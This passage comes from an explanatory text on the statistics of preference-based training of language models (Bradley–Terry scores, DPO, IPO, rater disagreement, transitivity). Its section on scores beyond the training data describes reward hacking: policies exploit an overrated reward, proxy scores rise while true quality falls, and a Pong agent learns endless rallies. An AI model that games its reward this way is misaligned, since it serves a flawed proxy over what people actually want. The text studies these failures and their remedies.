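The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. We can find the best probabilities by asking when no small change would help. If we move a little probability from response B to response A, the average changes in proportion to the value of this expression for A minus its value for B. At the optimum no such move can raise the average, so the expression must have the same value for every response. Call that value c. Solving for π(y) gives

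π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) × exp(−c/β)

The last factor is the same for every response and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from this factor, training multiplies each original probability by exp(r/β). It therefore multiplies the original odds between two responses by exp(gap/β).

The table shows the effect of optimal training when two responses' scores differ by 1 natural unit (a 73% preference) and the original model was equally likely to give either response. The four values of β come from an experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

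| β | Factor on the odds | Better response's share of the two after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | nearly 100% |

With β = 1, the trained model gives the better response as often as raters prefer it. With β = 0.1, it almost never gives the other response, even though raters would prefer that one more than a quarter of the time.

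The missing common zero doesn't affect the optimum here. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt never changes it. Adding 10, for example, multiplies each probability by exp(10/β), and this factor cancels when we make the probabilities add up to 1. Such offsets can still make training less stable before it reaches the optimum, and developers have tried to reduce this instability by subtracting a baseline from the rewards.

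The scale of chess ratings is only a convention, but the scale of rewards affects how the trained model behaves. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 22,000, and doubling the rewards would raise that factor to 485 million. A developer who doubles the rewards must also double β to keep the model's behavior the same.

Anything that changes the scale of the preference data therefore changes the result of training. In an earlier example, random votes from careless raters shrank a gap of 200 Elo points to 132. With β = 0.1, a gap of 200 points multiplies the odds by 100,000, while a gap of 132 multiplies them by about 2,000. The random votes would therefore make the change in the odds 50 times smaller.

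Only the order of the scores matters when picking the best of 500 responses. In training with a penalty, their scale matters too, because the gaps between scores determine how far each response's probability moves. Two reward models that rank all responses identically can therefore lead to quite different language models.

### A language model as its own reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to train language models without a separate reward model. If we solve it for the reward, we get

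r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + c

where c depends on the prompt but not on the response. Any language model therefore implies a reward. A response scores highly if the trained model gives it much more often than the original did. When we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, c cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes

−log σ(β ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

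Every term is a probability that one of the two language models can compute. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on this loss directly. At the start, the trained and original models are identical, so every gap is zero and the model predicts 50% for every comparison. With β = 0.1, predicting a 73% preference requires changing the odds between the two responses by a factor of 22,000.

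Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to 1 − p. This is again the Elo correction, but here it changes what the model writes. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate without this weight.

DPO was tested on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In a separate test, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO avoids fitting a separate reward model, but it still assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences.

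### Scores beyond the training data

The factor exp(r/β) amplifies errors in the reward as well as real differences in quality. Suppose that every response to a prompt is equally good, but the reward model scores one strange response 1.5 units too high. Suppose also that the original model gives that response once in a million times. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of exp(15), or about 3.3 million, and the optimal trained model gives it 77% of the time. In practice, training could make the response more common only after the model had produced it during training.

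A chess player who was lucky enough to be overrated by 1.5 natural units, about 260 points, would soon lose those points because every new game tests the rating. A reward model gets no similar test if developers stop collecting comparisons before they train the language model.

When Christiano and colleagues trained a system to play the video game Pong using comparisons collected only at the beginning, the reward model learned just part of the task. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The researchers concluded that raters should keep comparing new behaviour as training goes on.

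*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains why a reward model that predicts existing comparisons well can still misjudge the responses produced during training. Training shifts the language model towards responses with high predicted rewards, and accuracy on the old responses doesn't guarantee accuracy on these new ones. An experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises, found that optimising an imperfect reward model can eventually make responses worse according to a stronger reward model.

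*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern with rewards based on *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a good response. In a test on medical questions unlike those used in training, a more trustworthy "gold" score rose to 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell. The proxy score, which represents the reward being optimised, kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These rewards didn't come from a Bradley–Terry model, so replacing the formula wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem.

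DPO has no separate reward model, but it doesn't avoid this problem, because it usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a theoretical result on how varied those comparisons must be. To be sure of reaching the best model, methods like DPO need data that cover the responses of every model that training could produce. Methods that generate new responses during training, such as PPO, need data that cover only the best model's responses. This may explain why PPO has done better than DPO in some experiments with less varied data.

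One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, since the models are less likely to all overrate the same strange response. Another is to keep updating the reward model with new comparisons. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), combining reward models can substantially reduce the problem, while updating them has helped only under some conditions.

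### Margins between responses

The usual loss records which response a rater chose but not how much better it was. A *margin* m adds this information:

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The chosen response's score must now exceed the rejected response's by m before the loss falls to 0.69. Developers can use the same margin for all comparisons or an *adaptive* margin that is larger for stronger preferences.

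Margins change what the scores mean. Suppose raters prefer one response to another 73% of the time, and we apply a margin of 1 to every comparison. The best-fitting gap becomes 1.65 instead of 1, which the Elo formula would convert to an 84% preference. With β = 0.1, training on these scores would multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 14 million instead of 22,000. A developer who adds a margin may therefore need to choose β again.

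*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) sets margins using judgements of which of two preferences is stronger. If a labeller prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the current gap between the scores of C and D becomes the margin for A over B. The two pairs can belong to different prompts, which helps put gaps on a common scale but doesn't give the prompts a common zero.

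They added these margins to DPO and trained a 3-billion-parameter language model. In their first experiment, they simulated the labels from scores that other language models had given each response. One version gave every preference equal weight as the stronger of a pair. The other paired preferences at random, so clear preferences were more often the stronger of the pair.

| Method | Accuracy on new comparisons | Win rate against plain DPO |
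|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margins from the original scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Compared preferences, equal weight | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The most accurate scoring method did not lead to the best responses from the model trained on its scores. It was more accurate than the other methods on close comparisons but less accurate on clear ones. Accuracy counts every comparison equally, while the quality of the trained model probably depends more on getting the large differences right.

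These results are promising, but the win rates come from a reward model that agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of the prompts Chittepu and colleagues checked. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences itself. The random-pair method again won about 62% of the time, but its accuracy was 63.0%, barely above plain DPO's 62.8%. The task might be harder or easier for human labellers than for GPT-4.1-mini.

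*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra labels. Its reward model can also generate text, and the margin depends on how much more probability the model assigns to the chosen response than to the rejected one. The paper reports a 13% improvement over the usual Bradley–Terry model at ranking responses in role-playing conversations. The method also selects and rewrites additional training data, so the margin may not account for all of the improvement. A margin based on the model's own probabilities could also reinforce its mistakes.

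Some developers now use reward models that write a critique of both responses before choosing one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these models often choose correctly for bad reasons. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With only two options, a model can often guess the right one, so training that rewards only the choice also rewards lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues got better results when they also rewarded critiques that made the same main points as a human's.

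## What a score gap means when people disagree

In chess, a weaker player sometimes wins because both players perform unevenly. Votes between two responses can vary for at least three reasons. A rater may waver and choose differently on another day. A rater may also misread a response or press the wrong button. Or two raters may want different things, in which case each would give the same answer every time and they would always disagree. The fitted score gap depends only on the share of votes each response gets, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

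*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include a rater's identity, if developers pool the votes anonymously, and a rater's instructions, if some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness.

### Reliability and strength of preference

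Suppose we could measure how much a choice matters to someone, from 1 for a mild preference to 10 for a strong one. Suppose also that each rater always makes the same choice when shown the same pair. Here are three groups of raters.

| Raters | Votes for A | Fitted gap | Average benefit of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers A | 100% | infinite | 1 |
| Half strongly prefer A, half strongly prefer B | 50% | 0 | 0 |
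| 55% mildly prefer A, 45% strongly prefer B | 55% | A leads by 35 points | −3.95 |

The score gap measures how reliably raters choose A over B, not how much better A is. In the first group, A wins every comparison, so no finite gap fits best, even though nobody cares much about the difference. In the second, the gap is zero, as it would be if everyone found the responses equally good. In the third, A scores higher even though switching from B to A would do far more harm than good.

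The result changes if raters choose less consistently when their preferences are weaker, because the votes then partly reflect how strong the preferences are. Suppose each rater in the third group follows the Bradley–Terry model, and those who prefer A do so by 0.5 natural units while those who prefer B do so by 3. The raters with the mild preference choose A only 62% of the time, while those with the strong preference choose B 95% of the time. A gets 36% of the votes and trails B by 97 Elo points.

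The raters' own gaps average 187 points in B's favour, nearly twice the fitted gap, because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. A rater whose preference doubles from 3 units to 6 goes from choosing B 95% of the time to 99.8%, which hardly affects the total. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on combining different people's preferences, similarly concludes that the standard fit can give too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones.

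### Choice frequency as a measure of strength

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist, had a similar problem in 1860 when he tried to measure sensation. An experimenter can't directly measure how heavy a weight feels, but can find the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change that people detect on a fixed share of trials. Fechner took each just-noticeable difference as one unit of sensation. If someone can barely tell 100 grams from 102, and 1,000 grams from 1,020, both steps count as the same increase in felt heaviness. Thurstone's scale follows the same reasoning, because its unit is the spread of people's judgements.

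There is good reason to read a score gap as strength of preference. If a person's judgement contains a fixed amount of noise, they will choose more consistently when the difference between two options is larger, so how often they choose an option tracks how strongly they prefer it. Raters also don't have to put a number on their feelings, which people may do in different ways.

The argument holds only if the noise is the same size in every comparison and, when votes are pooled, for every rater. It also assumes that equally detectable differences feel equally large. The American psychologist S. S. Stevens disputed this in the 1950s after asking people to assign numbers directly to sensations such as loudness. Their numbers did not rise in proportion to the number of just-noticeable differences.

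Response times offer a second source of evidence. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The *drift* is the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of A. With thresholds at +b and −b, a drift of v, and noise with variance 1 per unit of time,

log-odds of choosing A = 2bv

average time to choose = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

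The choices follow a logistic curve, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but response times can still distinguish two raters who almost always make the same choice. With b = 1, a rater with a drift of 3 chooses A 99.75% of the time and takes 0.33 time units on average. A rater with a drift of 6 chooses A more than 99.999% of the time and takes 0.17 time units on average. In 100 comparisons, both would probably choose A every time, but the second would be twice as fast.

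*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the average drift across a group of raters from a weighted average of their response times. The estimate is unbiased under the model and doesn't require many comparisons from each rater. In the third group above, the supporters of B would answer faster, so the estimate could rank B higher even though A has more votes.

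The method depends on how well drift represents strength of preference. It plausibly does so when someone chooses between two snacks. But a rater comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, and may decide quickly because one answer has an obvious mistake rather than because the choice matters much.

Developers can also ask raters how much better the preferred response is. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers working on the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset tested losses that give more weight to stronger preferences. If we give the third group's weak preferences a weight of 1 and its strong preferences a weight of 10, B leads by 365 points instead of trailing by 35. The reliability of that figure depends on how raters use the word "strongly".

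### Why a mixture of raters breaks the model

Even if every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, their pooled votes generally don't. For example, the pooled votes don't fit the model if half the raters score A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0 natural units and the other half are indifferent among the three.

| Comparison | Raters who care | Indifferent raters | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 50% | 69% |
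| B over C | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| A over C | 98% | 50% | 74% |

The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for each of the first two comparisons. Additivity therefore implies log-odds of 1.60 for A over C, or a rate of 83%, but the actual rate is 74%. Coin-flip votes broke additivity in the same way in an earlier example, but here nobody has made a mistake, and discarding the indifferent half would misrepresent the population.

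No scores fit all three rates, so the best fit depends on which pairs raters compare. With the same responses and raters, A leads C by about 219 points if the raters compare all three pairs equally often, and by 279 if they compare only A with B and B with C.

As with errors in chess ratings, variation in the gap pulls the average result towards 50%. If the gap has mean g and variance V across raters, the pooled rate is roughly

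σ(g) + ½ σ″(g) V

Here σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function, which is negative when g is positive. For A over C, the mean gap is 2 and the variance is 4. The mean alone gives 88%, and the correction lowers this to 72%, close to the true 74%. For A over B, the variance is only 1, so the correction is smaller.

To undo the shrinkage, we would have to know V. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no M-estimator can reliably estimate V from anonymous votes, however many there are. M-estimators minimise an average loss over the data, and they include maximum likelihood and most methods in practical use. Two votes per person are enough to avoid this problem, even if they concern different prompts, as long as the dataset identifies many such pairs.

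### Identifying types of rater

A different population can produce the same pooled rates as the half-indifferent one. Suppose that three quarters of raters score A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other quarter score them at 0, 2 and 4. The pooled rates are again 69%, 69% and 74%. Giving everyone A would disappoint nobody in the half-indifferent population, but here it would give a quarter of the people their least preferred response. If each rater votes only once, on one pair of responses, the votes can't show which population we have.

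*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves the general point for scores that are weighted sums of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ between raters. If half the raters have exactly the opposite weights to the other half, the votes on every pair split 50–50, just as they would if all the raters were indifferent.

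Their remedy is to let each rater choose the best of three responses.

| Population | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half favour A, half indifferent | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| Three quarters favour A, a quarter favour C | 65% | 12% | 23% |

B is the second choice of everyone in the second population, so it does badly when people can name only their favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem from economics. Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 that, given unlimited raters, choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the responses vary enough in their features, that the responses a rater sees don't depend on that rater's tastes, and that very extreme tastes are rare enough.

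Chidambaram and colleagues show that types of rater can also be identified from many pairwise choices by each rater, so Raheja and Pochhi go too far in describing rankings of three or more responses as necessary. Each rater must compare at least as many pairs as there are features, and the pairs must be sufficiently varied, which is hard to arrange when a reward model uses thousands of features.

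They tested the method on simulated people who each made one choice. Two of the simulated personalities were exact opposites. Their algorithm sorts raters into types and trains a separate language model for each type. For the two opposite types, the best of these models predicted 58% of preferences correctly after training on three-way choices, and 52% and 55% after training on pairs. Models trained with the true types known in advance reached 76% and 77%. Three-way choices helped, but with one choice per person the algorithm still failed to recover most of the difference.

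### Separating noise from stable disagreement

A low rate of agreement between raters doesn't show why they disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate the possible causes for a single pair of responses. They count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0, and describe the raters with three numbers:

- μ is the average answer.
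- τ is the variance between raters' own long-run averages, which measures stable disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that express no preference.

If raters must choose, and flip a fair coin when they have no preference, A gets a share (1 + μ)/2 of the votes. The votes therefore determine only μ. When A gets 55% of them, μ is 0.1, but τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, and up to 90% of the votes could be coin flips.

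Asking raters the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement is stable. Two different raters disagree more often than one rater disagrees with himself, and the difference between the two rates is exactly τ/2. Suppose A gets 60% of the votes, so two randomly chosen raters disagree 48% of the time. If a rater who sees the same pair again changes his answer 18% of the time, the difference is 30 percentage points and τ is 0.6. The total variance of the votes is 0.96, so about 63% of it is stable disagreement and the rest is wavering, error or indifference.

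Using repeated comparisons to separate noise from lasting preferences assumes that a rater's two answers are otherwise independent. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, so a random choice can look like a firm preference. Repeats also can't distinguish raters who waver between two options from those who are indifferent, so raters need a "no preference" button too.

Classifying one pair this way with 95% confidence requires about 15,000 repeated judgements and 61,000 ordinary votes under Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee, when τ and α lie at least 0.1 from the cut-offs between categories. The guarantee covers the worst case. Their method needed far fewer in simulations, but they didn't test it on real raters. A developer would do better to repeat a sample of comparisons and estimate τ for a whole category of prompts.

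Saravanan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of real preference datasets, in which Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement often came from unclear tasks, response style or refusals to answer, rather than from raters' errors. Someone who dislikes long answers will probably still dislike them tomorrow, so treating these votes as noise would discard real preferences.

### Ranking by average win rate

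Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even when pooled votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores rank responses by their *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value. It also uses a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a finite solution exists. Real reward models meet none of the three assumptions, so for them the result describes a tendency. The result extends Zermelo's result about ranking by number of wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that it holds regardless of why the votes vary.

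An item's Borda count depends on which other items are in the pool. Suppose 55% of raters rank three items A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest score. If we removed C, A would lead. This isn't necessarily a defect, since B is everyone's first or second choice while 45% of raters put A last.

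A's supporters could change the outcome by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's Borda count would then fall to 45%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 55%. Raters who want to influence a model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, whereas a chess player who wants a higher rating has to win more games.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that this ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Thurstone's noise meets this condition. The condition fails when one response divides people more than another.

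Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for students from poorer families, but a minority would benefit a great deal from the information. If the majority is 80% of users, an answer that includes this information scores 241 points lower than one that doesn't, even if including it would be much better on average.

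Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only comparisons will, for some population, rank options differently from a ranking by average benefit. In the third group at the start of this section, for example, the votes would be identical whether the supporters of B cared ten times as much as the others or half as much. The proof concerns raters who always choose the option they prefer at that moment, but part of what varies between moments can be noise.

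### When raters are nearly unanimous

The first group, in which everyone mildly prefers A, causes a different problem in training. Azar and colleagues examined it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) recounts, they start from a general objective. Training maximises the average of

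Ψ(probability that raters prefer y to y′)

minus β times the penalty for departing from the original model. Here y is the trained model's response, y′ comes from some fixed source of responses, and Ψ is any function we choose.

If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this average equals the reward of y minus a constant, so we get ordinary RLHF. The log-odds rise without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises them as much as going from 50% to 91%, and at 100% the reward outweighs any penalty.

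Azar and colleagues instead let Ψ be the probability itself. Training then maximises the average win rate against the fixed source, which is a Borda count. They call the method *identity preference optimisation* (IPO). Its loss for one comparison is

(β ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) − ½)²

The first two terms are DPO's score gap. DPO rewards any increase in this gap, while IPO penalises a gap above one half. If raters prefer the first of two responses with probability p, IPO's average loss is lowest when the gap is p − ½. The table shows the factor by which each method then multiplies the original odds, with β = 0.1.

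| Raters who prefer the first response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 73% | 22,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 |

The two penalties aren't equally strong at the same β, so only the pattern within each column matters. Raheja and Pochhi give the target gap as 1 instead of ½, which has the same effect as halving β.

When a pair gets only one vote, the recorded preference is always 100%, even if only 60% of raters would agree. A network that can memorise individual pairs will keep widening the score gap within each such pair for as long as training continues. In a small artificial test with a few fixed options, Azar and colleagues found that DPO could overfit in this way and that IPO could avoid it.

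It isn't clear that this matters much for large language models. The gaps are limited because a network shares its weights across all prompts and developers usually stop training early. In results that Raheja and Pochhi compile for one 8-billion-parameter model, IPO scored 24.8% and DPO scored 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's responses beat a reference model's.

### The cost to average welfare

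Voting theorists use a method's *distortion* to measure the harm from ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences. Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit of the option the method chooses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the concept to methods that train AI models on preferences.

Suppose 1% of users prefer A by 10 natural units, the other 99% prefer B by 0.025 units, and everyone votes according to the Bradley–Terry model. If each person's less preferred response counts as zero, A has an average benefit of 0.1 and B about 0.025. A's average benefit is about four times B's, but A gets only 49.9% of the votes.

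The votes give the wrong result because each person has at most one vote. Compared with someone who votes at random, a user who overwhelmingly prefers A adds half a vote to A's expected total, and a user who prefers B by a tiny amount, g units, adds about g/4 of a vote to B's. If a small share s of users strongly prefer A and the rest slightly prefer B, B wins when g is more than about 2s. If the strongest preference is M units, the ratio of average benefits when B wins is at most about M/2, which is 5 here.

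These figures apply to a developer who always chooses the response with more votes. The fitted gap in this example is less than one Elo point, so a model trained with β = 0.1 would still give A about 49% of the time if it started at 50%. The harm is greater when the majority is larger or the penalty is weaker.

### Distributions, groups and averages

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the network learns the mean and spread of a bell curve, and in another, it assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. A response that divides raters should get a wide distribution, even with unlimited data.

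They tested this on the dataset of Bai and colleagues, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. With the bell-curve version, the estimated share of score variation due to hidden context was 11% after training on the helpfulness votes alone, 23% on the harmlessness votes alone, and 47% on both. With the other version, the estimates were 37%, 47% and 59%. Both versions correctly gave higher estimates for the combined data, but the estimates differ too much for either to measure how divided the raters were. They also don't separate one rater's inconsistency from lasting disagreement between raters.

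They then tested the reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one, and how often it matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on harmless prompts. All but the first two models used the combined data. The cautious versions scored each response by a value near the bottom of its score distribution.

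| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness votes only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness votes only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

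The distributions helped only when the researchers used them cautiously. When the researchers used the average of each distribution instead, both versions scored harmful answers higher more often than the standard model did. Caution makes sense when helpfulness conflicts with safety, but it would also lower the score of a poem that some people love and others dislike.

Another option is to score each group of raters separately. Chidambaram and colleagues combine the models for their inferred types into one. They aim to keep the worst-off group from losing much compared with having a model made for that group alone. On simulated users based on opinion polls from four countries, this reduced the worst group's loss from 3.18 with plain DPO to 1.73. On the simulated personalities, it fell only from 4.14 to 3.44.

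For many purposes, though, people need a pooled score. A company choosing which of two models to offer may want to know what share of its customers would pick each. For the third group at the start of this section, the right answer is 55%, however strongly the others feel. Low sensitivity to extreme preferences can also be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

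*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that if everyone must use the same model, its training should aim for the average reward across types of user. This argument does not support the usual fit, which averages votes instead of rewards. Estimating the average reward requires knowing who cast which votes, so developers have to record an anonymous identifier for each rater when they collect the data.

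## When no single score fits the comparisons

When raters want different things, their pooled votes usually violate additivity. Depending on which of three conditions the win rates satisfy, the result can be a prediction that is a few percentage points off or a ranking with the wrong item on top.

- A *consistent order* exists if, whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. Statisticians call this weak stochastic transitivity.
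- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires in addition that A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Items further apart in the order then give results that are at least as lopsided.
- *Additivity* fixes the A–C win rate exactly, because the log-odds of the other two pairs must add up to it.

Each condition implies the ones above it, and the Bradley–Terry model needs additivity.

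| A over B | B over C | A over C | Consistent order | Strong stochastic transitivity | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 80% | yes | yes | yes |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | yes | yes | no |
| 55% | 90% | 55% | yes | no | no |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | no | no | no |

Any model that gives each item one score and applies a rising link function satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because when B scores between A and C, the A–C gap is at least as large as the A–B or B–C gap. Changing the link function therefore can't fix a failure of strong stochastic transitivity, but it can sometimes help when only additivity fails. For example, the population in which half the raters were indifferent gave rates of 69% for A–B, 69% for B–C and 74% for A–C, and a curve that levels off at 75% fits these exactly.

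### Wrong percentages and wrong rankings

Suppose raters compare each pair of three items 30 times, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 20 to 10. The order is clear, but under the Bradley–Terry model A should beat C more often than it beats B, because C is weaker than B. The best-fitting scores are a compromise, with A about 81 Elo points above B and B about 81 above C. They predict a win rate of 61.5% for A over B and for B over C, and 72% for A over C, while the observed rate was 67% for all three pairs.

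With so few comparisons, the mismatch could be due to chance. If the fitted scores were the true ones, a mismatch at least this large would occur about 30% of the time. With 300 comparisons per pair and the same percentages, it would occur about 0.1% of the time.

The errors are worse when strong stochastic transitivity fails too. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of such cases. In one, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A should come first because it is favored against both opponents. But when all pairs play equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank players by total wins, and B wins more games overall because it beats C so often. The fit puts B about 63 points above A and predicts that A will win only 41% of their games.

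Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games have a consistent order but are not additive. They give each player a strength and a consistency. The log-odds of winning are the gap in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies, so a more consistent player beats weaker opponents more often and loses to stronger ones more often. In the example above, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 0.10, 2.10 and 1.05, reproduce all three rates. If everyone's consistency is 1, this is the ordinary Elo model. A more general version of the formula can also represent cycles, so fitting it shows whether the main pattern in a game is an order or a cycle.

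They fitted this version to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Among chess players who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern was a consistent order. The main pattern in StarCraft II was less clearly a consistent order, even among players who had met more than 200 times.

This is stronger evidence for a consistent order in chess than for additivity. The two-number model predicted unseen results of games between computer programs much better than Elo did, especially in cyclic games such as Blotto, where players secretly divide troops among battlefields. The improvement was smaller for human StarCraft II players, and the paper gives no such comparison for human chess players.

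### Similar items

A person would choose a trip to Paris over a trip to Rome half the time, but would always choose Paris plus one dollar over Paris alone. If a single score described these choices, Paris and Rome would have equal scores, and Paris plus one dollar would score far above both. But a dollar doesn't settle a choice between two cities, so the person is still torn between Paris plus one dollar and Rome. People usually credit this example to the American statistician L. J. Savage.

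The same thing can happen with responses to a prompt. Suppose raters split evenly between response A and a very different response B. We make a copy of A with one typing error. 95% of raters prefer A to the copy, but they still split evenly between the copy and B. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fit puts A 115 points above B, and B 115 points above the copy. It predicts that 66% of raters will prefer A to B, although they are evenly divided, and that only 79% will prefer A to the copy.

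The standard version of Thurstone's account of noisy performances assumes that the noise in one item is independent of the noise in the other, which seems to be false here. Whatever makes a rater like A today also makes that rater like the copy, so most of the noise cancels and the typing error usually determines the choice. How often raters choose A therefore depends on what the two responses have in common as well as on how good they are. A developer who fitted only the votes between A and its copy would find a 511-point gap caused entirely by one typing error.

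### Cycles in groups and in individuals

Three equal groups of raters rank three items. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The French mathematician Condorcet described such *majority cycles* in 1785. Every item wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, and more votes wouldn't improve these predictions.

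If three people each choose a ranking of three items at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18. A cycle occurs only if the other two people choose the two rotations of the first person's ranking. The chance rises to 8.8% with a very large number of people, and it is higher with more items. Real people don't choose their rankings at random, and some items are more popular than others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) therefore also analyses rankings drawn from Luce's model, which allows for differences in popularity. It cites a study from 2001 as evidence that cycles occur in real data.

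One person's choices can also form a cycle. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky, reported this using a series of gambles in which each larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some people ignored the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize, but the same people took the better chance when the gambles came from opposite ends of the series, where the difference was large.

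Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed this kind of evidence in 2011. If a person switches between the three rotated rankings, their choices will show the same cycle as the three groups, even though their ranking is consistent at every moment. A majority cycle therefore doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are circular.

A stricter test uses the fact that at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true in any ranking. The rates for these three choices therefore can't add up to more than 200%, however often a person switches rankings. The rotated groups reach exactly 200%. No mixture of consistent rankings could produce rates of 70% for each choice, because they would add up to 210%. Regenwetter and his colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were compatible with changing but consistent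 rankings.

### How often the conditions fail

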